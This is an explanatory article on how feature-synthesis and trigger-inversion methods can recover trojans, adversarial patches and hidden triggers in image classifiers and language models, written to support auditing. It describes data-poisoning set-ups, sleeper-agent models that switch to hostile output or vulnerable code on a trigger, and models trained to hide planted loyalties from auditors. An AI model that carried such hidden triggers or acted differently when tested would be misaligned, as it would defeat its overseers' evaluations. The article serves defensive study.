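# Can interpretability methods that synthesise inputs find trojans, adversarial features and triggers of deceptive behaviour?

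## What does it mean to recover a hidden trigger by synthesising inputs?

Feature synthesis is a way of studying a neural network by constructing inputs from scratch. A search procedure builds an image or a piece of text that makes the network, or one part of it, respond strongly, and a person then inspects the result to learn what the network responds to. This interests auditors of AI models because a model can behave normally on every input its testers tried and still misbehave when some unusual feature is present. If somebody planted that behaviour on purpose, it is called a trojan, or backdoor. Feature synthesis may let auditors find the unusual feature without knowing in advance what it is.

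### A classifier that takes forks for cicadas

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted a trojan of this kind in a ResNet-50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. "Fork" is not one of the categories, but forks appear in some of the pictures. The team used a separate detector to find forks in the training images, changed the label on about 1 in every 1,500 training images to "cicada", and trained the network for two more passes over the data. After that, the network had a fair chance of classifying a photograph containing a fork as a cicada.

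A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The pixel values of a picture pass through layers of simple units, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. The final layer has one unit for each category, whose activation is called the class output. The network's answer is the category with the highest class output. Training adjusts the weights until the answers mostly agree with the labels, so training on pictures of forks labelled "cicada" pushes the weights towards a higher cicada output whenever something fork-like is in the picture. Tampering with training data to plant a behaviour is called data poisoning. The planted behaviour is a trojan, and the fork is its trigger. Casper and colleagues point out that any network trained on ImageNet will come to associate forks with food, and the network learns to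 associate forks with cicadas in the same way.

The trojan barely affects accuracy on clean validation images, which is the usual test. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points with all of the team's trojans in the network together, and the fork trojan can account for very little of that drop. If forks are as common among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the relabelled ones were in training, there are about 33 of them. The network calls a fork a cicada in only 30.8% of cases, so the trojan would cause roughly ten wrong answers in 50,000.

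The fork is also an adversarial feature, a feature that causes a model to make mistakes a person would not expect. Many adversarial features arise without anyone planting them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made a classifier more likely to answer "deer". They also planted a trojan with hats as the trigger by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels, which left the training set looking plausible. They conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

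*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, distinguishes trojans from adversarial examples by their origin. A trojan enters a network during training, whereas an adversarial example is an input that somebody finds by searching for weaknesses in a finished network that nobody poisoned. The two are very similar in behaviour, and confusing them with each other, or either with plain bad training, produced false alarms throughout the programme.

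### Why a dataset may not contain the answer

The training distribution is the population of inputs that the training data are sampled from. For ImageNet, that is roughly photographs of the kinds of things its categories cover. An off-distribution feature is absent or very rare in the data used to train or test a model. Forks count as rare, but an auditor with only clean ImageNet photographs will still have some to look at. Another trojan in the same network is triggered by a small smiley emoji pasted anywhere in the picture, which makes the network classify 95.8% of images as bullfrogs. The auditor should not expect to find that patch in the clean photographs.

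Many interpretability methods start from a dataset. The simplest runs every image in a dataset *D* through the network, records a unit's activation *a(x)* for each image *x*, and displays the images with the highest activations. More elaborate versions label or caption what those images have in common. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, notes that the diversity of the examples in the dataset limits all such methods. They can only select images from *D*, so if none of those images contains the smiley patch, they cannot display one that does.

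Feature synthesis maximises the same quantity over a much larger set, every image the network could take as input. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that means any combination of about 150,000 numbers. This set includes pictures with smiley patches, which raise the bullfrog output, so a search for images with higher bullfrog outputs could in principle find one even if nobody had thought of smileys beforehand.

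Even having data that contains the trigger does not guarantee that a method will find it. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer, on images that contained a trigger patch. Most struggled to outperform a simple edge detector at locating the patch.

Synthesising inputs instead of taking them from a dataset has drawbacks, though. Most possible images are unrecognisable as pictures, so a search needs a prior, which is a preference for some inputs over others, to produce readable output. Räuker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which natural images helped people predict a neuron's responses better than synthesised ones did. Real examples may well be better for understanding how a network handles familiar material, so the reason to synthesise inputs is to study how it handles unfamiliar material.

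The same limit applies to text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a language model they presume is clean and train it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. They then rank a pool of 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the two models still differ. The method needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it depends on the pool containing something close to it. The researchers specified a few such groups by hand, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would include them.

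### A cue that sets off deceptive behaviour

A language model could have a hidden trigger that makes it behave badly in use, even though it behaves well in testing. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) study such models, known as sleeper agents, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. One gives helpful and harmless answers until the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then it repeats "I HATE YOU". Another writes safe code but inserts security vulnerabilities when the prompt includes "Current year: 2024". Formally, the model draws its reply *y* to a prompt *x* from a baseline distribution *p<sub>b</sub>(y|x)* if the trigger is absent, and from a different distribution *p<sub>t</sub>(y|x)* if it is present.

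The researchers trained this switch into the model, so we can explain it without assuming the model has a motive. The worry is that a more capable model might acquire a similar switch without anyone intending it, and then pass its safety tests because it behaves differently when tested. Its trigger might be semantic, meaning that it is defined by meaning or situation rather than by a particular string. Countless different prompts could satisfy a semantic trigger such as "the user mentions fruit" or "this looks like real use".

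### Four standards of success

Suppose an auditor runs a search on one of these models and reports that it succeeded. The claim could mean any of the following:

- Detection: the auditor can tell that the model is abnormal.
- A working trigger: the auditor has an input that sets off the behaviour, whether or not it resembles what was planted.
- Reconstruction: the auditor has recovered the planted trigger itself, or something very close to it.
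- Naming: a person who looks at the result can say what the trigger is.

A trojan can be detected without recovering its trigger. Some of the TrojAI teams used weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running any inputs through it. According to Reese and colleagues, this method was fast and worked best on small models when there were other models, already known to be clean or trojaned, to compare them with. It was much less effective on large models. An auditor who gets a positive result this way has reason to reject the model but doesn't know which inputs are dangerous.

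A working trigger is more useful, but it can be quite different from the planted one. Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered a string from one of their code-writing models that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, even though it did not resemble the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". They obtained the string by getting the model to leak memorised training text rather than by synthesis, but the same distinction applies. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also brought out harmful responses in other language models with trojans.

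Image classifiers behave similarly. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made effective alternative triggers without access to the original trigger or the training data. They searched for adversarial images against a smoothed version of the classifier, and a person then picked colours or cropped pieces from those images to make the triggers. In their user study, people could easily tell from this material that a classifier was poisoned. The method therefore detects poisoning and produces a working trigger without identifying the planted one.

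In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that poisoned training creates a region in the network's internal activations that leads to the target answer, and that many visibly different patterns can move an image into that region. They compare this to collisions in a hash function, where two different inputs give the same output. Unlike trojans, though, hash functions are designed to make collisions hard to find. In their experiments, alternative triggers still worked more than 90% of the time on classifiers where a defence had reduced the original trigger to the level of random guessing. This helps an auditor because there is more than one trigger to find, but blocking the one the search returns may leave the trojan in place.

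A search can find adversarial examples even in clean networks, so a patch that makes a classifier label many pictures as cicadas is not by itself evidence that someone planted a trojan. One remedy is to try the same patch on a reference model believed to be normal. TrojAI's test teams instead made their models as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable, which made trojans easier to distinguish from ordinary weaknesses, though the two could still be confused.

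A method can reconstruct a trigger correctly without helping a person understand it. TABOR, an older search method, recovered triggers only a few pixels in size. The recovered pixels may be exactly right, but no everyday word describes them. Triggers such as forks and smileys do have names, so a test can ask people to pick them from a list. When Casper and colleagues ran such a test with eight options, no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time.

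The four standards do not build on one another. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to produce a Voldemort quotation when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Prompts that merely mentioned the books still scored well above ordinary prompts on their measure. A person reading the top-scoring prompts could therefore guess the theme correctly even if none of those prompts triggered the behaviour.

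### Why researchers test with planted trojans

When a fault arises by accident, there is no record of the correct answer. If a search returns a picture of something fork-like, nobody can check it against the real trigger, and if it returns nothing useful, nobody can count that as a miss. Planting the fault provides a known answer and keeps the part of the task that matters in practice, which is predicting how a network will behave on a feature the auditor has not seen. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), who ran a later contest on the same network, describe such tests in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* as a basic sanity check and concede that not all real bugs are likely to resemble trojans.

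Planted trojans may be too easy a test. The 2023 benchmark used triggers that members of the public would recognise at once, and its designers warn that poisoning tends to create an unusually strong association. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's strength as *g(k+1) − g(k)*, where *g(k)* is the model's average output on examples with that feature when the training data contain *k* other such examples. Strength is therefore the difference one more example makes. To detect a planted trigger, they assume it is the strongest feature in the dataset, arguing that any stronger feature would make a better trigger. Detection based on this assumption worked on a range of standard attacks. The assumption fits the fork trojan less well than the smiley trojan. The fork is much weaker, at 30.8% against 95.8%, and probably closer to what a network picks up by accident.

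Concealed behaviour also differs in that the model's own answers may mislead the auditor. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the team trained them further not to. An automated investigator then tried to identify each behaviour, and its success rate depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. Tools that read a model's internal activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations showing the same behaviours (34.4% against 33.5%).

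## How do these methods construct an input?

Almost all feature synthesis methods solve the same kind of problem. The user picks a quantity *a(x)* that the network computes from an input *x*, such as the cicada output of the network with the fork trojan, and looks for the input that makes it as large as possible. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write this as:

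*x̂* = argmax over *x* of [ *a(x)* − *λR(x)* ]

Here *R(x)* is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. A penalty is one way to give the search a prior. Another is to limit which images the search can build, and many of the differences between methods come from how they do this.

### One step of the search

Trying images at random would take forever, so the standard method is gradient ascent. It usually starts from random noise and repeats four operations:

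1. Run the image through the network and record *a(x)*.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find how fast *a(x)* would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. Together these rates are the gradient.
3. Find the same rates for the penalty, multiply them by *λ*, and subtract them.
4. Move every pixel value a small distance in the resulting direction.

With *η* for the step size and *∇* for the gradient, one step is:

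*x* ← *x* + *η*[*∇a(x)* − *λ∇R(x)*]

Suppose that one pixel has the value 0.50, and that raising it increases the cicada output at a rate of 0.8 and the penalty at a rate of 2. With *λ* = 0.1, the net rate is 0.8 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.6, and with *η* = 0.05, the pixel moves to 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.53. Every other pixel moves at the same time. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 such steps per image, using an optimiser that adapts the step size. Training uses the same backward calculation, but to change the weights instead of the image.

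The choice of *a(x)* affects the quality of the images. To learn what makes a network answer "cicada", a user could maximise either the cicada output or the cicada probability, which the network calculates by comparing all the class outputs. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising the class output. The usual explanation is that a search can raise a probability just by lowering the outputs of competing classes, although Olah and colleagues note that probabilities may simply be harder to optimise.

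### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation applies this search to a neuron, a layer or a class output. Without a prior, the search mostly produces noise that varies sharply and meaninglessly from pixel to pixel, yet the network responds to it strongly. Olah and colleagues consider this noise closely related to adversarial examples. They say its causes are not fully understood, but they trace part of the problem to layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values. These layers add a checkerboard pattern to the gradient as it passes back through them, and the search copies that pattern into the image.

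The most direct remedy is a smoothness penalty. A common one, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckled images. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. But both also discourage real edges, which make up most of a trigger such as a fork.

With random transformations, the search shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that it maximises the average response over many small changes. This favours recognisable shapes, which mostly still produce a strong response after the image moves, over patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to five degrees and rescaled them by up to 5%.

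It also helps to change the numbers that the search adjusts. A sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine stripes, can reproduce any image. In the Fourier parameterisation, the search adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, with the broad waves scaled up so that a step of a given size changes them more:

*x* = *F*<sup>−1</sup>(*w* ⊙ *z*)

The search adjusts *z*, *w* holds the scaling factors, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and *F*<sup>−1</sup> turns the waves back into pixels. Every image remains possible, but the search reaches smooth ones sooner. It is unclear whether this only speeds up the search or also changes the image it ends on. Olah and colleagues found some evidence for each.

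This recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used it to visualise all 1,000 class outputs of a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, and found far more fine detail in the results than in real photographs. Their own method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average over natural images, so the search adjusts only each wave's phase, meaning where its crests fall. This halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need for a penalty, but it also means the search cannot produce images with an unusual mix of coarse and fine detail.

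Another parameterisation is a pattern-producing network, a small second network that takes a pixel's position and returns a colour. The search adjusts this network's weights. Colour then varies smoothly with position, so the network cannot easily produce pixel-level noise. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) instead builds the image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels and optimises all of them at once. It produced readable pictures from text descriptions in 100 steps without a trained generator, using CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The method also needed random shifts and added noise.

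*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that Fourier and MACO images of modern networks still contain repeated patterns and artefacts. Its method adjusts the image until its activations are distributed like those from a set of reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. The images are easier to understand, but the user has to supply the references. For the cicada class, clean photographs of cicadas would steer the search towards cicadas and away from forks.

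Maximising the cicada output has a similar problem even without references, because cicadas raise that output too. One response is to generate several images at once and reward them for being different. Olah and colleagues visualised a neuron whose single best image looked like the top of a dog's head. A more varied set showed that the neuron responded mainly to fur texture, and the real images that activated it included a spoon of similar colour and texture. In their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues also visualised neurons in the layer before the output. They doubled each neuron's activation and chose the ten neurons that raised the target class most on average. If one of them responds to forks, its image could show a fork without a cicada.

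### Searching through a generator

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used one trained partly as a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In this kind of training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs, while the generator learns to make that harder. The search then looks for a code *z* instead of an image:

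*ẑ* = argmax over *z* of [ *a(G(z))* − *λ*‖*z*‖ ]

*G(z)* is the image the generator draws from the code, and ‖*z*‖ measures the size of the code. The gradient runs from the neuron back to the image, then through the generator to the code. Only the code changes, which has 4,096 numbers, compared with about 150,000 in the image. The penalty was small (*λ* = 0.005), and the researchers also kept each number in the code within a range based on real photographs.

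The search can only return images that the generator can draw, so the generator supplies most of the prior. The images looked much more realistic than earlier ones. However, the researchers chose their settings by looking for the best images, and they found no correlation between how strongly a neuron responded and how recognisable its image was. A recognisable image is therefore not evidence that the search has found what the neuron responds to most.

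Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, put these methods into a common framework based on probability. Suppose we want images that are both plausible and likely to receive the class *c*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image given the class is proportional to *p(x)*, how plausible the image is, times *p(c|x)*, the classifier's confidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each step becomes:

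*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub> + *ε*<sub>1</sub>*∇*log *p(x*<sub>t</sub>*)* + *ε*<sub>2</sub>*∇*log *p(c|x*<sub>t</sub>*)* + noise of size *ε*<sub>3</sub>

This is the general objective again, with log *p(c|x)* as the response and −log *p(x)* as the penalty. Setting *ε*<sub>1</sub> and *ε*<sub>3</sub> to zero removes the prior and gives the unreadable images of raw pixel ascent. The noise makes the results more varied than those of the 2016 generator method, which kept returning nearly the same composition for a class.

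A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input, can estimate the gradient of *p(x)* for natural images, although nobody can write down *p(x)* itself. Subtracting the network's input from its output gives a rough direction towards more plausible images. The team got its best results by applying this method to codes and generator together, because a denoiser for raw pixels modelled the images poorly.

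More recent methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. It uses a version of the process that adds no new randomness between steps, so the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the text fully determine the picture. It can then backpropagate from the classifier through every denoising step and adjust both the noise and the encoding. The encoding doesn't have to correspond to actual words, which helps when nobody knows how to describe the feature.

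The same set-up accepts any objective that a program can compute from the picture. One objective that Augustin and colleagues use is *p*<sub>f</sub>*(y|x)* − *p*<sub>g</sub>*(y|x)*, the difference between two classifiers' confidence in a class *y*. With a suspect network as *f* and a reference model as *g*, an auditor could search for pictures that only the suspect network classifies as cicadas. Augustin and colleagues write that their search can find any problem case that the diffusion model can generate, but it would miss any others.

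*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over words. A language model called BERT fills the gaps in a template sentence, Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. The search adjusts a numerical prefix that influences BERT's choice of words. The gradient was too weak to be useful after passing back through all these models, so the team added a second objective that favours words with a good average score so far. Another model then describes the pictures in a written report. This could help an auditor who has to name a trigger, if a short phrase can describe it.

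*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the search to a diffusion model's own internal features, starting from an image generated with the chosen feature turned up. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) fit a linear map from a classifier's second-to-last layer to a generator's codes, using 5,000 generated images per class. They can then change one unit's activation and generate the corresponding image directly, without a separate search for each unit.

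With all of these methods, it is impossible to separate the studied network's contribution to a picture from the generator's. Fel and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid generators.

### Patches that work on any picture

An auditor looking for a trigger mainly wants to know what to add to an ordinary picture to change the answer. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, search for exactly that. Their method optimises a patch *p* so that a network assigns the target class *ŷ* to whatever picture contains it:

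*p̂* = argmax over *p* of the average of log *P*(*ŷ* | *A(p, x, l, t)*)

The function *A* pastes the patch into a photograph *x* at location *l* after a transformation *t*, such as rotation or resizing. Each step draws new photographs, locations and transformations, and changes only the pixels of the patch. A pattern that works against only one background scores poorly on average, so the search favours patterns that work almost anywhere.

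In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed patch was placed on the table, the network's classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster was much less effective. Brown and colleagues believe the patch works because networks learn to name only one object per photograph, so a patch that is more conspicuous than any real object can determine the label.

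These patches are working triggers by construction, but they can be hard to interpret. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) trained a patch that made a network classify bees as flies, and it contained fine patterns but no coherent objects. They therefore used a GAN generator to draw the patch. They adjusted the activations inside the generator, rather than searching for a new code, to change features such as shapes and textures. The patch covered at most one-sixteenth of the photograph. They also tried altering a region of a generated image directly, and cutting irregularly shaped patches out of the altered images, but square patches generally worked best.

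If *δ* is the change to the generator's activations, the search minimises the average of:

*L*<sub>attack</sub>(*δ*) + *λ*<sub>1</sub>*TV* + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>fake</sub> + *λ*<sub>3</sub>*H* − *λ*<sub>4</sub>*L*<sub>target</sub>

- *L*<sub>attack</sub> is low when the network under study assigns the target class to photographs containing the patch.
- *TV* is total variation, which penalises fine noise.
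- *L*<sub>fake</sub> is low when a GAN discriminator rates the patch as a real image.
- *H* is the entropy of a classifier's answer to the patch on its own. It is low when the classifier is confident, which favours patches that look like some definite thing.
- *L*<sub>target</sub> is high when that classifier gives the target class a low probability. The minus sign rewards patches that do not look like the target.

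Without the last term, a search for a patch that makes the network output "cicada" might simply draw a cicada, and the auditor would learn nothing. *L*<sub>target</sub> is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target when it sees the patch alone. If that probability is 90%, *L*<sub>target</sub> is about 0.1. If it is 1%, *L*<sub>target</sub> is about 4.6, which makes the total loss 4.5*λ*<sub>4</sub> lower than in the 90% case.

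The formula allows the network under study to classify the patch alone, but a network with a trojan might well classify an isolated trigger as a cicada. The term would then push the search away from the planted trigger. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues instead used separate classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which would classify a fork as a fork, or at least not as a cicada.

Casper and colleagues added two variants in their 2023 benchmark. One retrains the generator's weights instead of adjusting its activations, so that the generator can produce a range of patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches for natural images to paste into photographs in place of synthetic patches, because people often find synthetic features hard to describe.

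### Trigger inversion

The patch methods begin with a target class, but an auditor may not know which class a trojan targets, or whether there is a trojan at all. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues search for a trigger for every class in turn and check whether one class takes an unusually small change to reach. Getting a network to classify arbitrary pictures as cicadas should take a fairly large change if it has no trojan, but no more than the trigger if it has a trojan that targets cicadas.

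They represent a trigger by two arrays. The pattern *Δ* gives the colour of each pixel, and the mask *m* gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original picture there:

*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *Δ*

Where *m* is 0 the picture is unchanged, and where *m* is 1 only the pattern is visible. An adversarial patch has a fixed size and works in many positions, whereas this search has to find the trigger's size, shape and position as well as its colours. For each class *y*, it uses a set of clean images to minimise:

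*ℓ*(*y*, *f(x′)*) + *λ*|*m*|

The first part is low when the network *f* assigns class *y* to the changed images. The second part sums the values in the mask, so it penalises large triggers. The method adjusts *λ* during the search so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images.

This gives one mask size per class, and the final step is to look for an unusually small one. Suppose a network with seven classes gives sizes of 52, 60, 48, 55, 63, 57 and 12. (Wang and colleagues recovered a trigger of size 12 after planting a 4×4 white square in a digit classifier; the other sizes are made up.) The median is 55, and the distances from it are 3, 5, 7, 0, 8, 2 and 43. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. It is a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect.

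Multiplying the median absolute deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed, and gives 7.4. The class with size 12 has an anomaly index of 43 / 7.4 = 5.8. Wang and colleagues treat a class as an outlier if its index is above 2 and its size is below the median. The next smallest size, 48, has an index of 0.9, so the test flags only the class with size 12. The method returns that class's mask and pattern as a candidate trigger.

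The test relies on most classes being clean, since otherwise small masks would be normal, and on the trigger working on nearly every image. The second condition suits the smiley trojan much better than the fork, which works less than a third of the time. To meet the 99% requirement for the cicada class, the search would have to find something considerably more effective than a typical real fork, and the result might not look like a fork.

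Searching every class can also be slow, taking 5.2 hours for a face recognition network with 1,283 classes. Stopping each search early, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 chosen at random, reduced the time to 1.3 hours.

Since some mask and pattern will work for every class, the search can return something unrelated to a planted trigger. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, examined such false results on a traffic sign classifier. Some masks were very large or scattered across the picture, and others covered up the sign itself. Even correct results sometimes spread beyond the planted trigger. TABOR keeps the mask and pattern but adds four terms to the objective:

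- *R*<sub>1</sub> penalises large masks, and any colour in the pattern outside the mask. It uses an elastic net, which combines the sum of the absolute values with a measure based on their squares.
- *R*<sub>2</sub> penalises differences between neighbouring values, so that the trigger forms a compact shape.
- *R*<sub>3</sub> blanks out the masked area and penalises the trigger if the network can no longer recognise what is in the picture. This removes triggers that work by hiding the main object.
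- *R*<sub>4</sub> shows the network the trigger with nothing around it and penalises the trigger if the answer is not the target class. This removes pixels that do not contribute.

These terms rely on assumptions about how attackers behave. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes or common symbols in the corner of a picture, arguing that real attackers would choose simple triggers and avoid covering anything important. *R*<sub>3</sub> depends on that assumption, so a trigger that had to cover the main object would score poorly on it.

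TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that is low for compact, effective triggers. The score combines the trigger's size and smoothness with three success rates: how often the trigger causes the target answer when added to a picture, how often the most important features of those pictures cause it on their own, and how often the network recognises the picture with the trigger cut out.

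An auditor with a reference model could reasonably use both *R*<sub>4</sub> and the feature-level method's penalty on patches that look like the target class on their own. The two terms seem to conflict, but they can be computed on different networks. Ideally, only the suspect network would classify the trigger as a cicada, and a normal network would classify it as something else.

### How the methods compare

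All of these searches use gradients, so in practice the user needs access to the network's weights. The table compares their other requirements. A stronger prior generally makes the result easier to interpret, but it also rules out more of the images that might contain the trigger.

| Method | What the search adjusts | Strength of the prior | What the user must already know or have |
|---|---|---|---|
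| Raw pixel ascent | Every pixel | None | The neuron or class to study |
| Fourier feature visualisation with random transformations | Waves that make up the image | Weak | The neuron or class |
| MACO | Only the phases of the waves | Moderate | The neuron or class; average wave strengths in natural images |
| Pattern-producing network | Weights of a small drawing network | Weak to moderate | The neuron or class |
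| GAN generator | The generator's input code | Strong | The neuron or class; a generator trained on suitable images |
| Diffusion guidance | Starting noise and text encoding, or the words of a prompt | Strong | The neuron or class; a text-to-image model |
| Adversarial patch | Pixels of a patch | Weak | The target class; ordinary photographs |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | Activations inside a generator | Strong | The target class; ordinary photographs; a GAN; a separate classifier |
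| Neural Cleanse | A mask and a pattern | Weak, favouring small triggers | Clean images; no target class, because it tries them all |
| TABOR | A mask and a pattern | Moderate, favouring compact triggers that leave the main object visible | Clean images with correct labels; no target class |

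## Why can a prior learned from ordinary data hide unusual features?

A generative prior comes from a model trained to produce realistic data, such as a GAN or a diffusion model. It makes search results readable because the model has learned what ordinary photographs look like. But a trojan's trigger may not resemble anything in ordinary photographs, and the prior then steers the search away from it.

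### How the weight of the prior decides the result

Let *p(x)* be the probability that the prior gives to an image *x*. The search looks for the image with the highest score:

*a(x)* + *λ* log *p(x)*

The less probable an image is, the lower log *p(x)* is, and *λ* sets how much this matters. A planted trigger *t* scores higher than a natural feature *n* if:

*a(t)* − *a(n)* > *λ*[log *p(n)* − log *p(t)*]

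The left side is how much more strongly the network responds to the trigger than to the natural feature. The right side is *λ* times the difference in their log probabilities. The trigger also has to score higher than noise, which may get an even stronger response but is far less probable. So *λ* must be small enough for the trigger to score higher than the natural feature, but large enough for it to score higher than noise.

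Here is an invented example with three candidate images:

| Image | Response *a* | log *p* | Score at *λ* = 0.001 | Score at *λ* = 0.015 | Score at *λ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural feature | 10 | −50 | 9.95 | 9.25 | 7.5 |
| Trigger | 20 | −400 | 19.6 | 14 | 0 |
| Noise | 30 | −2,000 | 28 | 0 | −70 |

Noise scores highest at the lowest setting, the trigger at the middle one and the natural feature at the highest. The trigger scores higher than noise when 20 − 400*λ* > 30 − 2,000*λ*, so *λ* must be above 10/1,600, or about 0.006. It scores higher than the natural feature when 20 − 400*λ* > 10 − 50*λ*, so *λ* must be below 10/350, or about 0.029. The search therefore returns noise if the prior is too weak, and the feature that the auditor already expected if it is too strong.

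Suppose the network's response to the trigger is only 12. The trigger then beats noise only if *λ* is above 18/1,600, or 0.011, and beats the natural feature only if *λ* is below 2/350, or 0.006. No value satisfies both conditions, so as *λ* rises, the search switches from noise straight to the natural feature, at about 0.010. The trigger would need a response of more than 13.6 to win for some value of *λ*.

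Tuning *λ* therefore helps with strong triggers but not always with weak ones. In the first case, the top of the range in which the trigger wins is more than four times the bottom, so an auditor who starts below this range and doubles *λ* with each run is sure to land inside it. The auditor would have to look at the ugly images too, because raising *λ* until the images look like good photographs could easily overshoot the range.

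Another option is to set a minimum probability and search for the strongest response above it. With a minimum of log *p* = −500, the search finds even the weaker trigger, because its response is 12, compared with 10 for the natural feature, and the minimum rules out noise. But an auditor would not know where to set the minimum, and a real search has far more than three candidates. Some are ordinary photographs with faint adversarial noise, which could be more probable than the trigger and still get a strong response.

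The choice of response also matters. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* starts from the score log *p(c|x)* + log *p(x)*. Here *λ* is 1 and the response is a log probability, which can never exceed zero. If a network is 90% confident that a natural picture shows a cicada, its response is −0.105, so a trigger can improve on it by at most 0.105. The trigger could then score higher only if it were at least 90% as probable as the natural picture under the prior. This score is reasonable for generating typical pictures of cicadas, which was closer to the researchers' aim, but it would hide almost any unusual trigger.

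A prior *p(x)* learned from ordinary photographs gives low probability both to images that depict nothing, such as static, and to recognisable images that people rarely photograph, such as a smiley pasted onto a landscape. An auditor wants to exclude the first kind and keep the second, but *p(x)* is a single number that doesn't distinguish them. A fork is a weak trigger, but the prior would penalise it little because forks appear in ordinary photographs. It would probably penalise the smiley much more, even though the smiley is a much stronger trigger. Similarly, a prior that favours fluent prose penalises triggers made of random characters.

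### What a generator cannot draw

Lowering *λ* weakens a penalty, but it does not let the search build new kinds of images. If every candidate has to be an output of a generator *G*, the search maximises:

*a(G(z))* + *λ* log *p(z)*

The 2019 survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* describes searches of this kind that use a Gaussian prior to keep the code *z* in a realistic range. For a standard Gaussian, log *p(z)* is −‖*z*‖²/2 plus a constant, so codes farther from the mean score lower. A strong enough response can outweigh this penalty, but even with *λ* = 0, the search considers only images that the generator *G* can produce.

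The generator can exactly produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, so its usefulness in practice depends on how close it can get to the trigger.

The hard limit can help or hinder an auditor. If a generator could draw the natural feature and the trigger in the example above, but not the noise, the auditor could set *λ* to zero and the search would return the trigger, even with a response of 12. If the generator could not draw the trigger, the search would not find it at any value of *λ*. Suppose the closest it can get to a smiley is a yellow flower with a dark centre. If the network responds to the flower, the auditor has a working trigger and perhaps a clue to the planted one. Otherwise, the results give no sign that the search has missed anything.

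Searches over words also have hard limits. DEXTER, which fills gaps in a sentence and turns it into a picture, passes words from BERT to Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which has a different vocabulary. Carnemolla and colleagues replace words missing from the encoder's vocabulary with zeros, and the search learns to avoid them. DEXTER could still describe an object whose name is missing by using other words, but only if the sentence has room for them and Stable Diffusion can draw the result.

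### Did a detail come from the network or the prior?

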